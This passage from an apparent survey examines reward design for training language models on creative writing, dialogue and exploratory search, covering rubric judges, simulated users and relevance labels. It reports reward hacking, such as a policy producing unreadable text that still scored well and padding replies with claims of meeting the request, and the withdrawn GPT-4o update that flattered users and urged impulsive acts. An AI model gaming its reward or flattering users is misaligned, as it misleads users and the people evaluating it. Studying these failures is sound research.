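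Their experiment on academic papers shows why a score on the training rubrics can mislead. After one round of training, the policy's score on those rubrics rose from 8.1 to 11.0, but its score on a second set, written to expose its remaining faults, fell from 10.4 to 7.0. A second round of training reversed this drop. The story policy had only one round, so its score of 8.2 may also overstate its quality.

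### Comparing one rollout with another

*Writing-Zero* scores responses in pairs instead of giving each text an absolute score. Jia and colleagues first trained a judge model on about 10,000 preference pairs, mostly in Chinese, rewarding it when it scored the human-preferred response higher. The judge reads two responses, writes criteria suited to them, criticizes both and gives each a score from 0 to 10.

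The training software picks one rollout from each group at random as a temporary reference, and the judge compares the others with it. A rollout that beats the reference gets an advantage of +1, and any other gets −1. If the third best of eight rollouts is the reference, the two better ones get +1 and the five worse ones get −1, however small the differences. The software skips a prompt when the reference wins or loses nearly every comparison. Because the reference comes from the current policy, the standard rises as the policy improves.

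Writing-Zero's score on 211 test prompts rose from 1.23 to 3.84, compared with 2.83 for GRPO with a single-score reward model. These scores came from a separate reward model, which the researchers trained on human preferences for those prompts. The single-score run produced largely unreadable text, yet it scored 8.87 on WritingBench, a public benchmark graded by a language model, while Writing-Zero scored 8.29. The single-score run also added far more text explaining how well the response met the request.

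Jia and colleagues collected human judgments only for a related policy, Writing-R1, which started from a fine-tuned model. On 166 prompts, people preferred Writing-R1 to its starting model 47 times, preferred the starting model 13 times and saw no difference 106 times. They preferred it to a version trained with the single-score reward model 28 times and preferred that version 18 times, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The pairwise judge was less accurate than the single-score model on fixed pairs. The comparison on the 211 prompts changed both the judge and the way of computing advantages, so either or both could explain the better result.

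*Rewarding Creativity*, published in January 2026, uses the same random reference with a judge trained for stories. Screenwriters compared more than 4,000 pairs of story continuations, and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote an explanation and a verdict for each pair. The researchers kept about 1,400 explanations whose verdict matched the screenwriter's regardless of which story came first. They fine-tuned the judge on these, then trained it with reinforcement learning on the remaining pairs and on other pairs where several language models agreed. An appendix describes the preference data as machine-annotated, so it isn't clear how much of the reward reflects the screenwriters' taste.

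The policy was a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model that received character profiles, the plot so far and an outline of what should happen next. On 300 new prompts, human annotators preferred its stories to Gemini 2.5 Pro's in 59.1 percent of comparisons and preferred Gemini's in 25.4 percent. It also won 62.7 percent of comparisons with a policy trained in the same way but with a single-score reward model. This evidence is stronger than that for most of the other methods, because people judged the final stories and the second comparison changed only the reward model.

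### How much of writing can be checked

Some requirements in creative writing have right answers that a program can check, such as a word count, a required phrase or a poem's number of lines. *RLMR* (Liao, Zhang et al., 2025) tested whether such checks are a sufficient reward by training policies on quality alone, on constraints alone and on both.

A reward model trained on 200,000 human comparisons scored quality, and a language model checked whether each rollout met every stated constraint. The method subtracts a penalty from the quality score of every rollout that breaks one. The penalty is just large enough to put all these rollouts below the group's average:

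penalty = (n × h + n × γ − S) / (n − k)

In the formula, n is the number of rollouts, k the number that break a constraint, h the highest score among those k, S the sum of all the scores, and γ the required distance below the average. Suppose three rollouts score 7, 8 and 4, the second exceeds the word limit, and γ is 1. Without a penalty, the second gets the highest advantage, +0.98. The formula gives a penalty of (24 + 3 − 19) / 2 = 4. Subtracting it from the second score makes the scores 7, 4 and 4 and the advantages +1.41, −0.71 and −0.71.

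The rule can also favor dull writing. If the scores are 8, 8 and 3 and only the last rollout obeys the limit, the penalty is 8, and training makes only the weakest text more likely.

The table shows results for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The first two columns measure writing quality, and the last two measure how well the policy follows instructions.

| Training reward | WritingBench | Wins against reference answers (%) | ComplexBench (%) | IFEval (%) |
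|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.14 | 3.9 | 74.8 | 83.4 |
| Quality only | 7.05 | 8.0 | 68.4 | 80.4 |
| Constraints only | 5.73 | 1.2 | 83.9 | 82.8 |
| Average of both | 7.13 | 6.4 | 73.9 | 84.0 |
| Quality with penalty | 7.93 | 11.6 | 79.0 | 86.7 |

Training on the constraint checks alone made the writing worse than it was before training, so the checks can't replace a measure of quality. Training on the quality score alone made the policy worse at following instructions, and its responses grew to more than 1,400 tokens on average. The checks therefore provide information that the quality score lacks.

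Claude models graded the two quality columns, while a different kind of model provided the training reward. People also compared policies on 200 prompts. The policy trained with the penalty won 45.5 percent of comparisons with the quality-only policy and 33.5 percent of comparisons with the policy trained on the average. The abstract reports a win rate of 72.75 percent, which matches neither figure.

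In one example from the paper, the task was to write a doctor's reply to a grateful patient, with a prescribed opening and closing sentence. The quality-only policy wrote a warm letter but left out the opening sentence, and received 3 points. The policy trained on the average included both sentences but wrote formulaic text between them, and received 2 points. A program could have checked whether the two sentences were present, but not how good the text between them was.

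Continuity is harder to check than length or form. There is a definite answer to whether a character who died in chapter two speaks in chapter nine, unless the story contains a ghost or a flashback. But finding it requires interpreting the story, so the checker would be a judge, which would make errors. Liao and colleagues checked constraints on length, format and required content, but not consistency across a long plot. The judge in *Rewarding Creativity* considers character consistency, but only as one factor in its overall preference.

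### Criteria written for each prompt

*Writer-R1* (Zhao, Zu and colleagues, 2026) uses a different rubric for each request. A language model proposes 15 to 20 aspects of quality for the request, merges them into 5 to 8, and describes what a text must do to earn each range of scores. It does this before reinforcement learning, and the rubric then stays fixed. The policy also receives the rubric with the request, before it writes.

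The researchers built rubrics for 19,000 prompts. They fine-tuned the policy on about 15,000 of these prompts, using the best of five responses from a larger model for each, and used the rest for reinforcement learning. On WritingBench, the 4-billion-parameter policy rose from 0.681 to 0.816 after fine-tuning and to 0.863 after reinforcement learning. With rubrics written in a single step, it scored 0.719 after fine-tuning and 0.766 after reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning added 0.047 in both cases, so the advantage of the more careful rubrics was already present after fine-tuning.

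WritingBench's own judge scored these texts. It is a different model from the training judge, but it also uses criteria written for each request. Most of the benchmark covers practical writing, such as business and academic documents. Four experts also rated anonymized responses, and their average rating rose from 0.546 to 0.708. Because the experts used the same criteria and scoring rules as the language models that judged the same texts, their ratings show that the policy met those criteria better, but not that readers without a rubric would prefer its writing.

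### Reasoning reconstructed from finished texts

Wang, Que and colleagues (2025), in *Reverse-Engineered Reasoning for Open-Ended Generation*, avoid reinforcement learning by starting from texts that already seem good. Their sources included popular stories from a Reddit writing forum and books from Project Gutenberg, for which GPT-4o invented suitable prompts. A language model drafts a plan that could have led to the text, then revises it one part at a time. The method keeps whichever revision makes the finished text least surprising to the model, as measured by its perplexity:

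perplexity = exp(−average log-probability per token)

If a better plan raises the typical probability of a token from 0.20 to 0.25, perplexity falls from 5 to 4. The researchers then fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on 20,000 examples, each with a prompt, a plan and a text, and also on reasoning examples from mathematics, science and programming.

The plan need not resemble the author's own thinking. The model that revises it can see the finished text and could lower the perplexity by quoting it, so the instructions forbid copying. Wang and colleagues report that the trained model substantially outperformed other open models and was competitive with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 on benchmarks graded mainly by language models. Training used no judge that the model could exploit, but the model also got no feedback on its own bad writing.

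### Loss of variety

A reward can rank every pair of stories correctly and still lead the policy to write in one style. Suppose quiet, melancholy stories score 8.1 on average and comic ones score 8.0. The policy then gets the highest average reward by always writing melancholy stories, because repeating a style doesn't lower the score. GRPO adds to the problem because it tends to make one good answer more likely at the expense of other good answers.

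Language models share recognizable habits, including clichés. Chakrabarty and colleagues prompted models from three companies to imitate 50 different authors, and an automatic detector identified 97 percent of the passages as AI-written. After fine-tuning on a single author's works, the detector identified only 3 percent. This comparison doesn't show how much of the uniformity came from reinforcement learning, since the models had been through several kinds of training.

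*Aligning Autoresearch* measured style before and after reinforcement learning on stories. The table compares the policy's continuations with those of the original authors.

| Feature | Original authors | Before training | Rubric reward | Rubric and style reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words per sentence | 17.1 | 13.4 | 27.1 | 19.7 |
| Paragraphs | 6.9 | 5.1 | 3.6 | 5.7 |
| Semicolons per 100 words | 0.91 | 0.15 | 1.44 | 0.93 |
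| Question and exclamation marks per 100 words | 1.11 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| Rubric score | 10.0 | 2.8 | 8.2 | 8.2 |

With the rubric reward alone, the policy's sentences went from too short to much too long while its rubric score nearly tripled. The style reward in the last column comes from a program that measures such features and compares them with those of the original author's continuation of the same story. This reward moved most features closer to the authors' values without lowering the rubric score. Because the target changes from book to book, it encourages different styles for different stories, but not different continuations of the same story.

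In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) tried to preserve variety by changing the reward during training. When they trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on a fixed rubric, the reward kept rising while story quality stopped improving. The model also repeated phrases more often and occasionally inserted foreign words. Their method starts with one criterion and adds another every 100 steps, because in runs with a single criterion, overall quality peaked at about that point and then fell. The newest criterion gets half the weight. A frozen copy of the starting model compares the rollouts in pairs, and each rollout's reward is based on the share of comparisons it wins.

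Three professional annotators preferred the trained policy's stories to the starting model's in 70.5 percent of comparisons, so the gain was not limited to scores from the judge used in training. The policy's entropy, which measures how unpredictable its token choices are, ended at 93 percent of its initial value, compared with 73 percent for the fixed rubric. Entropy is only an indirect measure of variety, because a policy can vary its wording and still tell the same story every time. A more direct test would be to have readers compare several stories that each policy wrote for the same prompt.

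Motwani and colleagues also added a bonus for exploration. The policy's win rate against the starting model fell from 73.9 to 60.0 percent on one fiction benchmark and from 69.3 to 48.9 percent on another, while its score on a third rose from 80.9 to 82.2. Adding a further reward for usefulness raised the two win rates to 66.0 and 51.1 percent. Language models judged all three benchmarks, so part of the drop could reflect a bias against unfamiliar writing.

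## Open dialogue and exploratory retrieval

A reader can judge a story once it is complete, but a person's goal can change during a conversation or a search on an unfamiliar subject. For example, a man looks up the price of heat pumps, reads that his house needs insulation first, and stops caring about the price. A label based on his opening question would still favor an answer that gives an accurate price.

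A developer can wait for a signal from later in the conversation, but the later it comes, the harder it is to tell which reply led to it.

### Signals from users

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down applies to one specific reply. But the user gives it before acting on the advice, and most users may never rate anything. Those who do may also favor replies that agree with them, as paid raters do.

A rating of a whole conversation can reflect its outcome, but it doesn't show which replies were good or bad. If an assistant misleads a user in its second reply and corrects itself in its ninth, the user may still give a high rating, and an update based on that rating alone would make the misleading reply more likely too. GRPO is also hard to use with real users because it compares several rollouts from the same starting point, and a user who repeats a conversation will remember the earlier attempts.

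Later behavior, such as whether people return, can be measured without ratings, but it is ambiguous. Someone who leaves after one reply may have found the answer or given up, and someone who comes back every evening may find the assistant useful or may have become dependent on it. Rewarding time spent would favor an assistant that prolongs conversations unnecessarily.

A simulated user is a language model that plays the part of a person. It can repeat a conversation from the same point as often as training requires and score every reply. The policy then learns to get high scores from the simulated user, which may not react as people do.

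### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and started withdrawing it four days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data.

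OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. To see how this can happen, suppose the primary reward scores a candid reply 1 point above a flattering one, while each of two new signals scores the flattering reply 2 points higher. If one new signal gets 20 percent of the weight, the candid reply still leads by 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 points. If both are added at 20 percent each, the flattering reply leads by 0.2. OpenAI did not publish its actual weights and described its explanation as an early assessment, so the ratings' contribution to the flattery is unknown.

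Before release, automatic evaluations of the update looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, judging by their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. A test that relies partly on the same kind of rating as the reward will tend to miss the same faults. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway. It later promised to add such tests and to treat concerns about behavior as grounds for blocking a release, even when the numbers look good.

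OpenAI said in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help with advice that people regret the next day. But after a month a user has read hundreds of replies, so their satisfaction is weak evidence about any one of them. A person can also remain satisfied with an assistant that always agrees with them.

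### Rewarding a simulated user's mood

In *RLVER*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained a policy on conversations with simulated users who needed emotional support. A language model, DeepSeek-V3, played each user from a description of the person's character, situation, goal and hidden intention. After each of the policy's replies, DeepSeek-V3 reasoned about how the user would feel, updated an emotion score between 0 and 100, and wrote the user's next message. A conversation lasted at most ten turns, and its reward was the final emotion score divided by 100.

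The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 500 such scenarios. Training with PPO and an instruction to reason before each reply raised its average final score on the test conversations from 13.3 to 79.2, close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 82.4. The share of conversations that failed, with a final score below 10, fell from 76 to 9 percent. The gain on everyday small talk was smaller, from 37.8 to 62.1. The model's score on MATH-500 hardly changed.

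Wang and colleagues call these rewards verifiable because the simulator derives each change in the score through fixed reasoning steps. Nothing outside the simulator confirms the score, so "verifiable" is a weaker claim here than it is for a mathematics answer. Wang and colleagues also cite evidence that the scores correlate with established psychological measures of empathy. That supports using the simulator as a test, but training can push a policy toward replies that the simulator and people rate differently.

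During training, the policy praised users and expressed empathy more often, while advice remained rare. The researchers interpret this as a move from shallow solutions to genuine empathy. However, a reward for the user's final mood would encourage the same change even if the praise were empty, and the prompt told the policy to improve a friend's mood or grow closer to the friend. Some evidence supports the researchers' interpretation. Early in training, advice tended to lower the emotion score, but by the end of the run with PPO and reasoning it tended to raise it, so the policy may have learned when advice is welcome. The simulation does not cover the user's later life, so the score does not measure whether the advice would turn out to be bad.

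The researchers built a stricter simulator that accepted 33 percent of the policy's approaches instead of 52 percent and was more reserved about its feelings and needs. They trained policies with each simulator and tested each policy on both.

| Simulator in training | Reasoning before replies | Score with ordinary simulator | Score with stricter simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | 79.2 | 59.6 |
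| Ordinary | No | 61.7 | 47.7 |
| Stricter | Yes | 66.4 | 44.7 |
| Stricter | No | 19.8 | 25.9 |

The policies trained with the stricter simulator did worse even on the stricter test. The researchers suggest that a reserved user gives a weak policy too little feedback to learn what works. The results in the table also depend heavily on the simulator. The best policy lost almost 20 points when the simulated user became less forthcoming, although the same framework produced both users. A test with people would be more informative than either simulated test.

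### Reasoning before a chat reply

Reasoning also helps when a reward model scores a single reply. In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) had policies write out their reasoning before answering about 7,500 real user requests. A reward model trained on human preferences scored the replies. For comparison, they trained matching policies that answered directly.

When trained with GRPO, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 44.0 on three chat benchmarks if it reasoned before responding and 35.8 if it did not. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the averages were 39.2 and 31.8. The benefit was less consistent in creative writing, where Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained 0.7 points from reasoning but a policy that started from the pretrained Llama model lost 3.3.

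Models that had learned to reason only on mathematics did poorly at chat. Bhaskar and colleagues found that these models scored 10 to 25 points lower on average than the team's own models across chat and creative writing. The reasoning apparently has to suit the task, for example by listing what the user asked for and revising a plan.

Language models graded the chat benchmarks, so the gains may partly reflect habits that such judges score highly. The reward model also scores one reply at a time, so this training can't teach a policy to accept a slightly lower score now for a better conversation later. Training with the simulated users in *RLVER* can teach this in principle, because the reward depends only on the user's mood at the end of the conversation.

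### Looking up a fact

A search with a definite target, such as the year George Eliot was born, can end when the person recognizes the answer. Someone exploring a subject reads, compares sources, learns new terms and changes the question, often with no clear point at which to stop.

In *Search-R1*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained policies for searches with a definite target. The policy reasons about a question and may write a search query. Software then fetches three passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia and inserts them into the policy's text. The policy can search again or give its final answer, which receives a reward of 1 if it matches the reference answer exactly and 0 if it doesn't. No one labels the queries or passages, but training makes useful queries more likely because they tend to lead to right answers.

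The update skips the inserted passages because the policy didn't write them. When the update included them, average accuracy on seven question-answering datasets fell from 43.1 to 34.3 percent. Without reinforcement learning, the same 7-billion-parameter model reached 30.4 percent when given passages from a single search. The policy learned to search more often during training.

Exact matching rejects some right answers, such as "NYC" for "New York City". *Goal-Directed Search Outperforms Goal-Agnostic Memory Compression in Long-Context Memory Tasks* (Zheng, McKee and colleagues, 2025) used a softer reward for a policy that searches old conversations. A judge decides whether the answer means the same as the reference, and the reward is that verdict multiplied by a score for shared words. If the reference is "7 May", the answer "7 May" scores 1, while "She left on 7 May" scores 0.57. Accuracy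 on conversations outside the training set rose from 48.6 to 66.8 percent. The researchers left out one category of question because it had no reference answers.

Favoring short answers makes sense when a user is looking something up. A user exploring a subject needs an account of it, so grading against a single reference answer would penalize other good answers, as it does with novel recommendations.

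*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) tested several search policies on four benchmarks of long research answers. Search-R1, which was trained to find short answers, averaged 14.9. A newer 8-billion-parameter model with simple retrieval and no search training averaged 36.5, and the paper's own policy, trained on long answers, averaged 65.6. The comparison exaggerates the effect of the reward, because Search-R1 started from an older model and did not give citations, which count toward the score on one benchmark. Still, skill at finding short answers was not enough for writing a report.

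### Relevance labels

A developer can also reward a policy for the documents it finds. This reward relies on labels from assessors, who record which documents are relevant to each query. They cannot read a whole collection, so they usually judge only documents that existing search systems ranked highly. Scoring software then commonly treats unjudged documents as irrelevant.

Suppose one rollout finds ten documents, of which four are labeled relevant, four are useful but unjudged, and two are useless. Its measured precision is 40 percent, although 80 percent of the documents are useful. Another rollout finds six documents labeled relevant and four useless ones, so its measured and actual precision are both 60 percent. Training favors the second rollout. This error is systematic because it penalizes any approach that finds documents the older systems missed. The penalty is greatest for exploration,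 since finding such documents is part of its purpose.

Assessors also disagree about the documents they do read, because each must guess what the person searching wanted. This matters less when developers compare two search engines over many queries, since one assessor's preferences are unlikely to favor the same engine every time. For a single query, the choice of assessor can determine which documents count as right.

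Someone who searches for "heat pump noise" may be choosing a heat pump and want a quiet model, or may live next door to a loud one and want to know the legal limit. The table shows four possible pairs of results and two ways of scoring them.

| Results | Useful to buyer | Useful to neighbor | Average share useful | People with a useful result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two buying guides | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 50% | 50% |
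| Two pages on noise limits | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 50% | 50% |
| One of each | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 50% | 100% |
| Neither | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 0% | 0% |

If the assessor imagines only the buyer and the reward is the share of useful results, GRPO gives the pair of buying guides an advantage of +1.51 and the pair of pages on noise limits −0.90, the same as results that help nobody. If the reward is the average share for both people, the mixture and both one-sided pairs tie at +0.58, so training does not favor the mixture. If the reward is the share of people who find at least one useful result, the mixture gets +1.41 and both one-sided pairs get 0. More careful assessors would not settle which reward is right, because that depends on whether one useful document is enough.

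The two people's next queries would probably differ, but a label attached to the first query can't reflect that difference. The buyer may also become interested in noise limits after reading that they exist, and then a document that was useless to him at the start becomes the one he needs.

### Turning experts' reasons into a reward

In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) used people's explanations to reward the search query itself. Their policy, a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model, rewrites a user's question before passing it to a fixed search engine. The researchers, who work at the investment company Vanguard, wanted a method for fields such as finance, where only an expert can tell whether a rewrite is good.

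They had about 100 rewrites graded from 0 to 2 on whether the retrieved documents answered the question. For each rewrite, the annotator also explained why it had worked or failed. The explanations became a rubric with four weighted criteria: keeping the user's intent (0.35), keeping important names and terms (0.25), being specific (0.25) and being a clean query (0.15). A judge gives 0, 1 or 2 points for each criterion. Before training, the researchers checked that the weighted scores ranked rewrites in much the same order as the human grades.

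The final reward combines the rubric with a score for the retrieved passages:

reward = a × retrieval score + (1 − a) × rubric score

The retrieval score is higher when passages containing the reference answer appear near the top of the results. It falls if the rewrite drops the question's main words or is badly formed. The table compares the rewards by how often a passage with the answer appeared among the first three results. GRPO learns from differences in reward within a group of eight rewrites, so the last column gives the share of groups that had such differences.

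| Reward | Answer in first three (%) | Groups with different rewards (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (original question) | 71.91 | – |
| None (untrained rewriting) | 67.90 | – |
| Answer found or not | 67.96 | 6.5 |
| Retrieval score only | 71.94 | 41.4 |
| Retrieval score and rubric (a = 0.85) | 74.00 | 44.6 |

The policy trained with the yes-or-no reward did about as well as untrained rewriting, and worse than sending the original question. Comparing it with the policies trained on graded scores isn't entirely fair, because the software replaced groups with equal rewards only in the graded-score runs. The last two rows don't have this problem. They suggest that the rubric added about two points, and that most of this gain did not come from having more informative groups, since their number hardly changed.

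The rubric also made the policy's performance depend less on how many results the reward covered. A policy trained on the first ten results with the retrieval score alone found the answer in the first three results 68.98 percent of the time. With the rubric, policies trained on ten results did so more than 73.5 percent of the time. Two judges not used in training also rated the final answers slightly higher when the reward included the rubric. Each setting had a single run.

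Bansal and colleagues tested the method on a different kind of task from the one they designed it for. They used Natural Questions, a dataset of general questions with reference answers, and the retrieval score is based on finding the text of those answers. That part of the reward would need a replacement in a field without reference answers. The most heavily weighted criterion also penalizes rewrites that drift from the original question. This is sensible for a lookup, but a person who is exploring may need to change direction.

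### Rubrics that change during training

For long research answers, *DR Tulu* starts with a rubric and adds to it during training. Before training, a language model reads search results for each question and writes criteria that stay in use throughout. At every training step, it also reads the policy's rollouts, including the search results they contain, and writes new criteria. Some reward a useful fact or approach that is in a rollout but not yet in the rubric. Others penalize a bad habit, such as copying retrieved passages word for word to make the citations look accurate.

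To keep the list short, the software drops any added criterion on which all rollouts get the same score, and keeps those whose scores vary most. Suppose all four rollouts on heat pumps mention the price, but only two mention noise limits. The software drops the price criterion, whose scores have a standard deviation of 0, and keeps the noise criterion, whose scores have a standard deviation of 0.5. This suits GRPO, which can't learn from a criterion on which all rollouts score the same. But variation doesn't measure importance, so a trivial detail that half the rollouts include ranks above a vital one that none of them includes.

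Shao and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter policy this way, after fine-tuning it on examples from GPT-5. Reinforcement learning raised its average score on the four benchmarks from 53.9 to 65.6, with gains on all four. In a separate comparison, a policy trained with only the initial criteria scored up to 2 points lower than one trained with the changing criteria as well, and the gap widened as training continued. Most of the improvement therefore doesn't depend on changing the rubric.

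The researchers also compared three kinds of fixed rubric in shorter runs of 500 steps on science questions.

| Rubric | ScholarQA | HealthBench | ResearchQA | DeepResearchBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Before these runs) | 73.4 | 37.5 | 68.6 | 39.4 | 54.7 |
| The same for every question | 80.6 | 36.0 | 65.0 | 37.5 | 54.8 |
| Written without searching | 83.2 | 34.8 | 66.6 | 37.6 | 55.6 |
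| Written from search results | 82.8 | 37.9 | 66.9 | 39.3 | 56.7 |

Searching before writing the rubric gave the best average, but nearly all the improvement over the starting policy came from ScholarQA, a benchmark of scientific questions that also scores citations. The other three scores stayed level or fell. The search-based rubric had the advantage because it lowered those three scores less than the alternatives did.

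The policy improved even without a very strong judge. When Qwen3-8B, the model from which the policy started, both wrote and applied the rubrics, the average rose by 4.4 points in 1,000 steps, compared with 5.7 points with GPT-4.1 models. A higher training reward did not always mean better benchmark results. This is partly expected with a changing rubric, because the software keeps removing criteria that every rollout meets, so the same score can require a better report later in training.

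Newer methods change the rubric in other ways. *RARE* (2026) replaces a criterion that all responses satisfy with one on which they still differ, and keeps the maximum score constant. A strict rubric can cause the opposite problem by giving every early response a low score. *EvoRubrics* (2026) addresses this by training the rubric-writing model against the policy. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) also trains both models together, and divides the updates between them according to how informative the rewards are.

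Another approach puts more work into the rubric before training. In *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model gathers evidence over several rounds and then writes criteria that a response either meets or doesn't. In *DEEPRUBRIC*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) create the criteria before the research request. A language model divides a topic into smaller and smaller questions and finds documents that answer each one. The smallest questions become the criteria, and the model then writes a research request that covers them. This avoids having to guess what a user needed from a short request.

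With about 9,000 such examples and 750 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning, an 8-billion-parameter policy matched or beat *DR Tulu*. Zhu and colleagues report that *DR Tulu* took about 13 times as many GPU-hours. The ratio would be 36 using the 27,000 hours that Shao and colleagues report for their final run, though the two teams used different hardware. Part of the difference may also come from searching a local collection during training instead of the web.

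Writing the question last makes the rubric fit the request by removing the uncertainty that defines exploration. The request already contains everything the rubric will test, whereas a person new to a subject leaves out things she doesn't yet know to ask about. The other methods don't solve this either, because they update their rubrics as the policy's answers change but keep the user's aim fixed at the opening question. A reward based on the user's changing aim would need a real or simulated person who reads the first findings and asks for something else.

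### What can be checked

Some parts of open dialogue and exploratory retrieval have right answers. In a conversation, a program can test whether the assistant used the requested language and whether a booking it claims to have made exists. A judge can check whether the assistant contradicted something the user said earlier. In a research report, a program can test whether a cited page exists and contains the sentence quoted from it.

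Checking whether a source supports a claim usually requires a judge, because the two are worded differently. The judge can make mistakes, but a careful reader with both texts can normally tell whether the claim is supported. In *DEEPRUBRIC*, half of the reward is for meeting the rubric, a fifth for citation quality, a fifth for format and a tenth for the use of search. In *DR Tulu*, switching off the citation reward partway through a run made little difference to the results.

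Rewarding citation accuracy alone would favor cautious reports. A report with two claims, both supported, scores 100 percent, while one with 20 claims, 18 of them supported, scores 90 percent but may be far more useful. A report can also give the wrong answer even when its claims are supported. On 47 expert-written questions about disease-causing gene variants, the *DR Tulu* policy was competitive with systems based on GPT-5 and Gemini in how well its sources supported its claims, but those systems included more of the facts that experts considered necessary.

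These questions had a list of necessary facts because experts had decided in advance what a good answer should contain. Someone exploring a topic has no such list. For example, whether a report on heat pumps should spend a page on insulation depends on the house of the reader, who may not know that insulation matters until they have read that page.
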